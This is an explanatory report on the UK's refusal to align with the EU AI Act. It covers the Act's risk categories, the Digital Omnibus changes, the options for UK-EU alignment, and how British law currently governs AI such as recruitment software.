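# The UK's refusal to align with the EU AI Act

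## What is the EU AI Act, and what would aligning with it mean?

In November 2026 the UK government told Bloomberg that it had "no intention" of accommodating the EU AI Act as a condition for closer relations with the European Union. The Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, as a regulation, binds companies in all 27 member states directly, without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. Britain left the EU in January 2020 and the single market at the end of that year, before the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Act therefore never became British law, although it does bind British firms that sell AI systems in the EU. Whether Britain should follow it anyway is still debated because the Labour government has worked since 2024 to rebuild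 relations with the EU without rejoining, a programme known as the reset.

The Act covers AI systems and AI models. An AI system is software that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is the trained core of such a system and needs other parts, such as a user interface, before anyone can use it. A chatbot, for example, is a system built around a language model. Most duties fall on providers and deployers. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the definitions of both in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool, the bank is the deployer and the company that built the tool is the provider.

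### Bans, labels and high-risk systems

The Act imposes stricter duties on AI systems that pose greater risks. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* sorts systems into four categories: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk. Systems in the last category face no requirements. An estimate from when the Commission was preparing its proposal put 85% of systems in that category. The estimate predates ChatGPT, so the share of systems with at least some transparency duties is probably larger today.

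Article 5 bans the practices in the top category outright. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes them in *Prohibited practices* as manipulative, exploitative, or forms of social control or surveillance. They include certain kinds of social scoring, and the use of software to read employees' emotions at work unless the software serves a medical or safety purpose.

Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent (so-called nudification apps). The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply not only to systems built for the purpose but also to any system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material, if its provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A general image generator with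 weak filters could therefore be banned. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system in order to make such material.

Transparency duties are much lighter. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect its origin. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI made it.

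The high-risk category accounts for most of the Act's detail and most of its cost to companies. A system can count as high-risk if it is a product that already needs outside safety checks under EU law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also count as high-risk if it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections.

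A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is almost certainly selling a high-risk system under the Act. Recruitment is on the Annex III list. Listed systems that pose no significant risk are exempt from the high-risk category, and a tool that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to the rule reproduced in *Chapter III* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, and scoring candidates on their likely performance is profiling.

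Before the first sale, then, the company has to work through the requirements that the legal reference site Eduverse collects in *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*:

- **Risk management.** The company identifies what could go wrong, including through misuse that it can reasonably foresee, then reduces those risks and tests the result. A ranking tool that learned from ten years of a firm's hiring decisions may have learned the firm's prejudices too. This work continues for as long as the product is in use.
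- **Data quality.** The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the company must look for bias in them. To do so it may even process sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity, but only if synthetic or anonymised data will not do the job, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.
- **Documentation and logs.** A technical file has to show how the system meets each requirement. The system itself must record events automatically, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. The employers who buy it must get usable instructions.
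- **Human oversight.** The design must let a recruiter understand the ranking's limits, disregard it and overrule it.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** These must be appropriate to the purpose and hold up throughout the product's life.

The company also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures that keep all of this going after the launch team has moved on. Finally, it must complete a conformity assessment to show that the AI system meets the requirements. For recruitment software, the company checks its own work, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. For products such as medical devices, the assessors who already check the device also check the AI.

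The employer who buys the software must also follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it is using the system. A rejected candidate can ask for an explanation of the system's part in the decision.

### General-purpose models and the 10^25 line

A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Its rules apply regardless of what a model will be used for, since nobody fully knows that at release. Guidelines the Commission published in July 2025 set a rough threshold, under which a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video.

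Every provider of such a model has four main duties, which the European Commission summarises in *Article 53*. The provider must keep technical documentation on training and testing ready for the authorities, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. The other two duties, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes in full, concern training data. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which generally allows text and data mining of works the miner can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has reserved the right. In practice, the provider therefore has to detect and respect such reservations. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the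 first two duties but still need the copyright policy and the summary.

A second, higher tier covers models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take under twelve days.

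The threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider may contest it by showing that its model does not pose such a risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It needs that power because the threshold measures the computation used to train a model, not the model's capabilities. As algorithms improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model, so a fixed threshold gradually stops matching what lawmakers meant it to cover. The Act therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when advances in the state of the art make this necessary.

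Open-source providers lose their exemption in this tier, and every provider in it has additional duties. A provider must notify the Commission if it has such a model or knows that it is building one. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), the provider must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and keep the model secure against theft and tampering. Most of the providers concerned have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties, as a last resort by taking a model off the market.

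### The maximum fines

The ceilings, which Eduverse lists in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, depend on the breach:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving the authorities misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
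| Breaches by providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. In 2026 the EU extended part of that relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small-business definition but have fewer than 750 employees. If a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million sells ranking software that breaks the high-risk rules, its maximum fine is now €3 million, down from €15 million. The extension does not cover banned practices, for which the same company still risks a fine of €35 million.

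### What the Digital Omnibus changed

That relief came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. That was six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. As of December 2026 the timetable looks like this:

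| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; Commission powers over model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of AI output by generative systems that were on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
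| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Commission had proposed the same two high-risk dates, but as the latest the duties could start. They could have started earlier if technical standards were ready. Parliament and the member states made the dates fixed. The European Union said it delayed the duties because the standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to check compliance.

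In December 2026, the part of the Act with the most detailed duties still does not apply to anyone. Even the original bans went a year and a half without full enforcement because the rules for enforcing them took effect only in August 2026, as the European Commission acknowledged in a report that year.

The delay also exempts more products, because the high-risk duties do not apply to those already on sale when the duties take effect. If the ranking software goes on sale in the EU before 2 December 2027, the company can keep selling it afterwards without meeting any of the requirements above, unless it significantly changes the design. One unit lawfully sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. How much this matters will depend on how often companies redesign their products, and AI companies do so often. Systems intended for public authorities must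 comply by August 2030, even if their design does not change.

Besides changing the dates, the Omnibus mostly loosens the Act's requirements. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Smaller firms can use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Machinery moves out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of "safety component", so software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient stays out of the high-risk category if its failure would not endanger anyone.

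The law became stricter in two ways. It added the two new bans, and it shifted power to Brussels. The AI Office now has sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The definitions and duties for general-purpose models, the chapter that matters most to the leading AI laboratories, hardly changed.

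### Four things that alignment can mean

Alignment here means making British rules match EU rules. Political attitudes towards it have changed a good deal. *UK-EU Alignment and Divergence* (2026), by the research group UK in a Changing Europe, contrasts Boris Johnson, who in December 2020 celebrated Britain's freedom to set its own standards, with Keir Starmer, who argued in early 2026 that closer alignment with the single market should be considered where it served the national interest. Alignment can take several quite different forms, and a government can refuse one while remaining open to another. These forms differ most in who writes the rules and who makes the final decision in a dispute.

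The UK could align by copying the law once. Parliament would pass an act with the same content as the EU's, which British courts would interpret and British regulators would enforce. Parliament could change it at any time. Britain did something similar with EU data protection law when it left the EU. But a copy would not update when the EU changed its own law. If Parliament had copied the AI Act in August 2024, British sellers of ranking software would have come under the full high-risk duties in August 2026, sixteen months before their competitors in the EU, unless Parliament had quickly passed a delay of its own. The EU would also still treat British companies like those from any other non-member country, and they would still have to show the EU's authorities that they complied.

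Under **dynamic alignment**, Britain would commit by treaty to follow the EU's rules as they change. The European Parliament and the member states' ministers would write those rules, and Britain might be consulted but would have no vote. Britain would also have to follow decisions by the Commission, which can change important parts of the AI Act without a new law. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses and the 10^25 threshold, and under the Omnibus it will decide by August 2027 which high-risk duties to relax where product law already gives equal protection.

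In May 2025 the UK and the EU agreed to negotiate a deal on food and plant health, under which an independent arbitration panel would handle disputes and the EU's Court of Justice would be the ultimate authority on questions of EU law. An AI deal on the same pattern would give that court the final say on the meaning of terms such as "high impact capabilities". The two sides would also have to agree on who supervises British developers of general-purpose models, because within the EU only the Commission does this.

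**Aligning one part.** Britain could adopt only part of the Act, such as the bans or the chapter on general-purpose models. This would narrow the commitment but leave open who controls the rules. If Britain copied a chapter on its own initiative, Parliament and the British courts would stay in charge of it. If Britain promised the EU to keep its version up to date, the EU would set the rules and the EU's Court of Justice would probably have the final say on them. Adopting one part would also be difficult in practice because the parts depend on each other. The chapter on general-purpose models, for instance, relies on the AI Office for templates, evaluations and enforcement, so Britain would need its own body with comparable powers or an agreement to use the EU's.

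Under **mutual recognition**, each side keeps writing its own rules and accepts the other's rules or tests as good enough. Each side's courts still interpret its own law, and if one government thinks the other has stopped honouring the deal, the dispute normally goes to a joint committee and then perhaps to arbitration. This is the obvious choice for a country that wants market access without having to adopt the other side's rules. In September 2026, techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, called for mutual recognition of comparable AI requirements (Figueiredo, *UK diplomats back closer EU AI ties, urge more European computing power*, 2026).

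Getting the EU to treat British rules as "comparable" would be difficult, because it would have to accept that they protect people about as well as its own, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the British approach as the lighter-touch one. A more modest agreement would cover only testing. A British laboratory would check a product against the EU's requirements, and the EU would accept the certificate. That could save significant money for a maker of medical devices, which needs an outside assessor anyway. It would not help the company with the ranking software, which assesses its own compliance and so has no certificate to recognise.

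## What did the government refuse, and had the EU asked for it?

The government refused to accept the AI Act as a condition of closer relations with the EU. It did not rule out working with the EU on AI or passing a British AI law. The EU does not appear to have set that condition in the reset negotiations. In 2025 it did make a narrower request, which Britain refused, to let the Act apply in full in Northern Ireland.

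### What the government ruled out

The statement to Bloomberg isn't evidence that the EU had made a demand, because a government can reject a deal before anyone offers it. The phrase "no intention" describes the government's plans at the time, and ministers could change them without breaking a law or a treaty.

Despite the refusal, Parliament could still choose to copy parts of the Act, such as the EU's bans, if it thought they were good rules. But ministers have shown little interest in stricter rules in general. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory outside testing of AI systems before their release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*. Britain could still copy most of the Act without such testing, because the Act relies mainly on companies checking their own systems.

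The government has also kept asking for cooperation that does not require identical rules. In June 2026 Peter Kyle, then business secretary, told a conference in Brussels that the two sides should explore a technology partnership modelled on the Technology Prosperity Deal that Britain signed with the United States in September 2025 (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). The American deal is a memorandum about joint work on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and it did not require Britain to adopt American law. In September senior British diplomats again backed deeper AI cooperation with the EU and argued that the two sides needed to increase Europe's computing power together, according to Figueiredo.

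A British AI law also remains possible. A government spokesperson said in September that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" as AI improves, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). By December, the government wanted international agreement on safeguards before legislating, and planned to seek it through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

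The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had set out the principle behind that plan on 30 November, in evidence to a committee of senior MPs. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said countries should urgently agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The EU is also a member of the G20, so if the plan succeeds, Britain and the EU could end up with some AI rules in common without either adopting the other's.

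The government took a similar position on finance in the same month. NEWSru.co.il's *Bloomberg* (2026), published on 10 November, reports that British officials told Bloomberg the government would not accept dynamic alignment in financial services, because it wanted to keep the City of London independent. Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, had already indicated in January that finance would stay outside any deal, after financial firms lobbied against a return to rules from Brussels. But Burnham's government is willing to follow EU rules as they change in other areas, most obviously food.

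### Where Britain has agreed to follow EU rules

Britain and the EU held their first summit in London on 19 May 2025. One result was the Common Understanding, a political document that lists what the two sides want to negotiate. It is not a treaty and does not itself change any law. Three of its economic projects, on food, carbon markets and electricity, involve dynamic alignment. UK in Changing Europe's *Divergence Tracker v13* (2025) describes the exchange: Britain commits to the EU's rules for a sector in return for much smoother access to the EU market in that sector. The tracker records 21 cases of British alignment, up from four in the previous edition, though not all of these were dynamic.

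**Food, plants and animals.** Since Brexit, a British company that exports meat to France has needed a certificate signed by a vet, and its lorry may be inspected at the border. The EU can drop these checks if it knows that the meat meets EU standards. If Britain later relaxed a rule on, say, animal medicines, the EU would no longer know that. The EU therefore wants Britain to follow the rules as they change, with only a short list of exceptions. Britain would contribute to the cost of the EU agencies and databases involved, and could comment on new rules while the EU drafts them. The government planned to pass the necessary law by the end of 2026, so that the agreement could take effect by mid-2027.

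**Emissions trading.** The UK and the EU both limit the greenhouse gases that power stations and heavy industry may emit, and require companies to hold an allowance for each tonne. Linking the two markets would let companies on each side use the other's allowances. But if one side issued too many, total emissions would rise, so a link needs common rules and a British limit at least as strict as the EU's. In return, British exporters of steel and cement could avoid the EU's carbon charge on imports.

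**Electricity.** Undersea cables connect Britain's grid to several EU countries. Inside the EU's electricity market, software matches buyers and sellers across borders and assigns cable space at the same time. Since Brexit, British traders have had to buy cable space separately, which makes trade less efficient. To rejoin the common system, Britain would have to use the same trading rules, and the EU also wants it to follow related rules on state subsidies, renewable energy and the environment.

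In all three cases, the rules Britain would follow are closely tied to the access it would get. That link is much weaker for AI. A British company selling recruitment software to a German employer faces no border inspection, and the EU would require the same things of the company even if Britain copied the Act. Alignment would make the sale easier only if the EU granted something extra.

### The request about Northern Ireland

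The EU did ask the UK to apply the AI Act, but only in Northern Ireland. Under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods so that lorries can cross the land border with Ireland without checks. When the EU amends one of those rules, the change normally applies in Northern Ireland too. An entirely new EU law within the agreement's scope applies only if the two sides agree in a joint committee to add it to the agreement.

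The EU asked for the AI Act to have full effect there, and the British government refused in the week before 2 May 2025, as UK officials confirmed to Hersey (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex. One factor was the government's ambition to keep Britain a leader in AI. It also asked to discuss further with the EU how to handle the Act.

The EU had a practical reason for its request. The Act covers AI safety components in products such as lifts, and EU rules on those products already apply in Northern Ireland. Suppose a Belfast manufacturer makes lifts in which an AI system decides when it is safe to close the doors. If the AI Act did not apply there, the company would have to follow the EU's lift rules at home but not its AI rules. It would still have to meet the AI rules before selling a lift in Dublin, but no official at the border would check that it had.

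If the joint committee cannot agree to add a new EU law or find another solution, the withdrawal agreement lets the EU take its own measures to deal with the gap. Under British law, ministers generally need support from both unionists and nationalists in the Northern Ireland Assembly before they can agree to add such a law.

This is the clearest case of the EU asking for the Act and the UK refusing it. But the EU based its request on an existing treaty and Northern Ireland's special position, and did not make the Act a condition of a new deal with the whole UK. The refusal did not stop the reset, and less than three weeks later the two sides held their first summit and agreed on the negotiations described above.

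### Was the Act a condition for the reset?

If the EU had made alignment with the AI Act a condition for closer relations in general, the negotiations should show some trace of it. In the UK Parliament's *Statement on UK-EU Relations* (2025), a minister reported in December on talks about energy, youth exchanges, education, cooperation between courts, law enforcement, food and carbon markets, but did not list AI. The list was incomplete, and negotiators don't publish everything they say to each other, so the EU could have made the demand privately.

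The conditions that the EU is known to have set are access to British waters, payment for participation in EU programmes, and compliance with EU rules in any sector where Britain gets special access. In May 2025 Britain agreed to keep its waters open to EU fishing boats until 2038. Britain's membership of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, is relevant because it concerns science and technology. Britain joined as an associated country on 1 January 2024, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, and has stayed in while the two sides have regulated AI differently. It pays to take part, but it didn't have to adopt the AI Act.

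Some in the British government also wanted to align with the EU's AI rules. In April 2026, technology ministers were resisting government plans to do so, according to TechRepublic's *UK Tech Ministers Opposing Government Plans to Align with EU AI Rules*. The November statement may therefore have settled a dispute within the British government as much as it responded to the EU.

The summit scheduled for 20 November 2026 in Brussels was the natural place for the EU to raise a new condition. Two days before, Euronews' *EU-UK summit* (2026) reported on leaked draft conclusions that would deepen ties on trade, defence and energy, but also revealed political divisions remaining ten years after the Brexit referendum. The AI Act is most likely to matter eventually in trade, and how much will depend on how far Britain wants to deepen those ties.

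Burnham has raised the possibility of Britain one day rejoining the EU. In late September he told the BBC that his government would look at options ranging from a customs union to closer ties with the single market, but would not change course before the next election, which is due by August 2029. In October Munchau (2026), in *Rejoining the EU would throttle Britain’s AI industry*, warned that a return to the EU would put British AI companies under the EU's rules. He is right about the legal effect, whatever one thinks of the harm he predicts. But the rules would apply as a consequence of membership, without the EU having to demand alignment.

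The same reasoning works for the steps short of membership. Some would bring the AI Act with them and others would not:

| Step towards the EU | Would Britain have to follow the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Deals on food, carbon markets and electricity | No. Each deal brings the EU's rules for its own sector. |
| A customs union | Not necessarily. A customs union deals mainly with tariffs, although Turkey's also requires it to follow many EU product rules. |
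| Single-market access for goods | Probably, at least for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. |
| Full single-market access without membership, on Norway's model | Almost certainly. |
| Membership | Yes, automatically. |

The government has so far asked only for deals like those in the first row. The EU would have a strong case for insisting on the AI Act for the arrangements in the third row and below, but Britain has not applied for any of them. So in November 2026 the government was rejecting a condition that would become realistic only if Britain asked for much more.

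### Why the EU resists selective access

The single market rests on the free movement of goods, services, capital and people, which the EU treats as a package. In April 2017, before the Brexit negotiations began, the leaders of the other 27 countries agreed that Britain could not take part in the single market sector by sector, and that a country outside the EU could not have the same benefits as a member without the same obligations. British governments have often run into this position since. The present government wants easier trade, but Labour ruled out rejoining the single market or the customs union, or bringing back free movement, in its 2024 manifesto.

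Part of the EU's argument concerns competition. If a British chemical plant could sell freely in the EU without following EU waste rules, it could save money and undercut a Dutch plant that has to follow them. Enforcement is also a problem. When a member state breaks a single-market rule, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. With a country outside the system, the EU mostly has to rely on whatever their treaty provides, and often its main option is to withdraw access.

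Politics inside the EU matters too, because every member accepts some rules it dislikes in exchange for others it wants. Poland might prefer to do without a climate rule, and France without some competition from foreign service companies. If Britain could keep only the parts it liked, politicians in EU countries would ask for the same, and members might no longer accept the rules as a whole.

The EU is more flexible in practice than its slogans suggest. The food agreement would give Britain special access for products such as sausages but not for banking, and Switzerland has negotiated access in particular sectors for decades. Britain might therefore ask why the EU says the package can't be split. But even the EU's selective deals come with obligations, such as those Britain would take on for food, and the EU decides which deals suit it. The EU gains from selling food to Britain with fewer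 checks, and British shoppers gain from buying it.

Because the EU negotiates by sector, it has little reason to ask Britain to adopt the AI Act in exchange for a food deal. But if Britain asked for wide access for products or digital services, the EU would expect it to follow the rules for those areas, which now include the AI Act. Asking for that access without the Act would be the kind of picking and choosing that the EU has resisted since 2017.

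### The dispute over cloud contracts

In one technology dispute before the November summit, Britain was the side making a request. The dispute concerned the Cloud and AI Development Act, a law the EU was discussing that would affect who may sell cloud computing and software to European governments. It is separate from the AI Act.

The proposal is the main part of a package on "technological sovereignty", meant to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign suppliers, especially American ones. Сизов (2026) reports in *Велика Британія наполягає на виключенні з нових правил ЄС щодо технологічного суверенітету*, on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, that it would sort suppliers into several tiers and that governments would use only EU suppliers for their most sensitive data. Britain wants its companies to be able to compete for contracts that the EU may reserve for European firms. It objects in particular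 to possible requirements that suppliers be physically based in the EU and meet limits on foreign ownership and control. The companies at risk include the telecoms group BT and Nscale, a British company that builds data centres for AI.

A limit on foreign ownership would be much harder for a British company to satisfy than a rule about location. Suppose a European health ministry wants to store patient records, and the law puts such records in the most protected tier. BT might satisfy a location rule by setting up a subsidiary and a data centre in Frankfurt, which would cost money but is common practice. Under an ownership limit, the difficulty would be that the subsidiary still belonged to a British group. Changing British AI law would not help with either requirement, because BT would still be a British company even if Parliament copied the whole AI Act.

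The EU's concern about ownership has some basis. A government can order a company under its jurisdiction to hand over data, even if the data is stored in another country. European officials worry mostly about American law, but Britain's Investigatory Powers Act also gives British authorities powers over data that companies hold abroad. In response, a government spokesperson said that Britain was working closely with the EU on the proposal as a trusted partner and was already deeply integrated into Europe's digital economy.

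Britain can also point to the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which opens many British and EU public contracts to each other's companies, and to the 2020 UK-EU trade deal, which goes further. Both agreements allow exceptions for national security. The EU could probably defend a restriction on military or intelligence data more easily than one on ordinary office software, so much will depend on how many contracts end up in the protected tiers.

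The disagreement is part of a wider one about "Made in Europe" rules, which would favour European suppliers in areas from cars to public contracts. The Industrial Accelerator Act, another important part of that agenda, left digital technologies, AI, quantum technologies and semiconductors off its list of strategic sectors in the version TechRepublic described. The cloud proposal is therefore the more serious threat to a company like Nscale.

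Britain lost a similar argument in 2025, when it tried to join SAFE, a €150 billion EU programme of loans for buying weapons. SAFE limits how much of each purchase can come from outside a group of mostly European countries. The talks collapsed that November because the two sides could not agree on how much Britain should pay. Canada reached a deal to join a few days later. The EU was evidently prepared to open a "European" scheme to companies from outside the EU, and the obstacle for Britain was the fee, not its regulations.

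## Which rules apply to AI in Britain instead?

Britain has no general law on AI. A company that builds or uses an AI system there has to follow the same laws as it would if it did the job without AI, such as those on data protection, discrimination, product safety and consumer rights. The regulators that already enforce those laws work out how they apply to AI. For hiring software, these laws give rejected applicants some of the same protection as the EU's rules, but they put few duties on the company that builds the software.

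### Five principles without legal force

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out this approach in March 2023 in a white paper, a document that explains a government's policy but doesn't change the law. It asked regulators to apply five principles, which Szczepański (2024), in *The United Kingdom and artificial intelligence*, lists for members of the European Parliament:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work reliably, and someone should manage their risks for as long as they are in use.
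- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and, to a suitable degree, how the system reaches its results.
- **Fairness.** Systems should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's legal rights.
- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who is responsible for a system.
- **Contestability and redress.** People should be able to challenge a harmful result.

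These aims are close to those of the EU AI Act, but the principles are not law. A regulator can act against a company that ignores the fairness principle only if the company has also broken a law that the regulator enforces, such as the ban on discrimination. In the white paper, the government expected Parliament to later require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. That duty would have bound the regulators but not the companies, and no government has introduced it.

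In practice, the rules for an AI system depend on which regulator oversees the activity it is used for. Burges Salmon's *Artificial Intelligence regulation update for start-ups* (2026) lists the main regulators as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for data protection, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the medicines and medical devices regulator, the competition authority and the communications regulator Ofcom.

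A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool deals mostly with the FCA, which has said it sees no need for an AI rulebook at this stage. It relies instead on general duties, which apply whether or not a bank uses AI to decide on a loan. For example, banks must try to achieve good outcomes for retail customers, and a named senior manager can be personally accountable if an area of the business goes wrong. The FCA also lets firms test AI products under its supervision, and the government has proposed an "AI Growth Lab" where companies could try out products while regulators temporarily relax some rules.

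Britain's reliance on existing regulators works best in industries where the regulator is already strong. The Financial Conduct Authority knows how banks work, can question them regularly and can withdraw their permission to operate. Recruitment has no equivalent regulator. Employers don't need a licence to hire people, and software companies don't need one to sell them tools that rank applicants.

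### What the ranking software has to comply with

Data protection law applies because CVs contain personal data. After Brexit, Britain kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as its own law, the UK GDPR. Most of its duties fall on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which in hiring is normally the employer. The software company usually handles the data on the employer's behalf, so it has narrower duties, such as keeping the data secure. It takes on the full duties if it uses applicants' CVs for its own purposes, for instance to train its next model.

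Before using the software, the employer will almost certainly need to write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to applicants and how the employer will reduce them. The assessment is the nearest British equivalent of the EU's risk management requirement, but the person writing it may work in human resources and know very little about how the seller trained the model.

Britain has loosened its rules on decisions that software makes alone. Previously, as in the EU, an employer could leave a significant decision about a job applicant entirely to software only if the applicant explicitly consented, a law authorised it, or the decision was necessary for a contract. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed this restriction for most decisions from February 2026. An employer may now let software reject applicants as long as it tells them about the decision and lets them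 respond to it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job, the software rejects the 1,800 it ranks lowest, and a recruiter reads the remaining 200 applications. The 1,800 can use these safeguards because no human took a meaningful part in rejecting them. If the recruiter had glanced at each of the 1,800 and clicked "reject", the employer might argue that a human had made the decision. The 2025 Act requires human involvement to be "meaningful" and makes the extent of profiling relevant to that test, but doesn't specify how much attention is enough. An employer therefore has some incentive to add a quick human check that doesn't affect the decision.

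The other main law is the Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland (Northern Ireland has its own equality laws). It prohibits employers from discriminating on grounds such as sex, race, age and disability, including when choosing whom to interview. It also covers indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't justify it.

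Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the employer's software shortlists 125 of the men (25%) and 75 of the women (15%). If the gap arises because the software marks down applicants for gaps in employment, which women more often have because of childcare, the employer must show that doing so is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If it can't, an employment tribunal can award compensation, with no upper limit. The employer is liable even if it didn't know how the software worked.

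But a woman who loses out in this way sees only a rejection email. She doesn't know the two success rates and may not know that the employer used software at all. If she can present facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none, but those facts are hard to get. She would also have to sue the employer, because the Equality Act applies to the software company only in limited circumstances, such as when it knowingly helps an employer to discriminate.

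Two regulators share responsibility for hiring software. The Information Commissioner's Office can demand information, inspect an organisation, order it to stop using data unlawfully and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate employers, support people's court cases and issue formal notices, but it can't impose fines. Neither approves the software before it goes on sale.

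Regulators can still find problems early by auditing companies. In November 2024 the ICO published the results of voluntary audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from details such as their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part.

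The table compares British law with what the EU AI Act will add to the EU's own data protection and equality laws:

| Question | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | British law now |
|---|---|---|
| Must the seller look for bias before the first sale? | Yes | No general duty. The employer is liable if its use of the software discriminates. |
| Must the seller keep a technical file and build in automatic logs? | Yes | No |
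| Must a human be able to overrule the ranking? | Yes, and the seller must design the software to allow it | An applicant can ask for human intervention after a significant decision by software alone. |
| Must the employer tell applicants that it uses AI? | Yes | It must tell them how it uses their data, with specific information about decisions by software alone. |
| Can a rejected applicant get an explanation? | Yes, even if a human made the final decision using the ranking | The specific right to information covers decisions by software alone. Applicants can also request their own data. |
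| Must the seller register the software? | Yes | No |
| What is the maximum fine? | €15 million or 3% of turnover | £17.5 million or 4%, for breaches of data protection law |

The EU AI Act and British law differ most in who has to look for problems, and when. Under the Act, the seller of hiring software has to check it before anyone applies for a job through it. In Britain, the employer has to consider the risks to people's data, but discrimination is often discovered only if a rejected applicant suspects it and takes action.

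For now, though, the difference is smaller than the table suggests. The EU's high-risk duties are still a year away, and they will mostly exempt software already on sale by then. The Equality Act already applies to any hiring method, including a spreadsheet too simple to count as AI.

Britain has no equivalent to the EU's ban on using AI to read emotions at work, which has applied since February 2025 and, according to the Commission's guidelines, also covers job candidates. A video-interview tool that scores applicants on how enthusiastic they look is therefore illegal in the EU, but an employer in Britain can use it if doing so complies with data protection and equality law. That may be difficult, since a tool that judges facial expressions could easily disadvantage autistic applicants.

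### The gaps between regulators

Critics argue that Britain's collection of general laws, each with its own regulator, leaves some harms uncovered. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that AI was regulated "only incidentally and not well", according to Computer Weekly.

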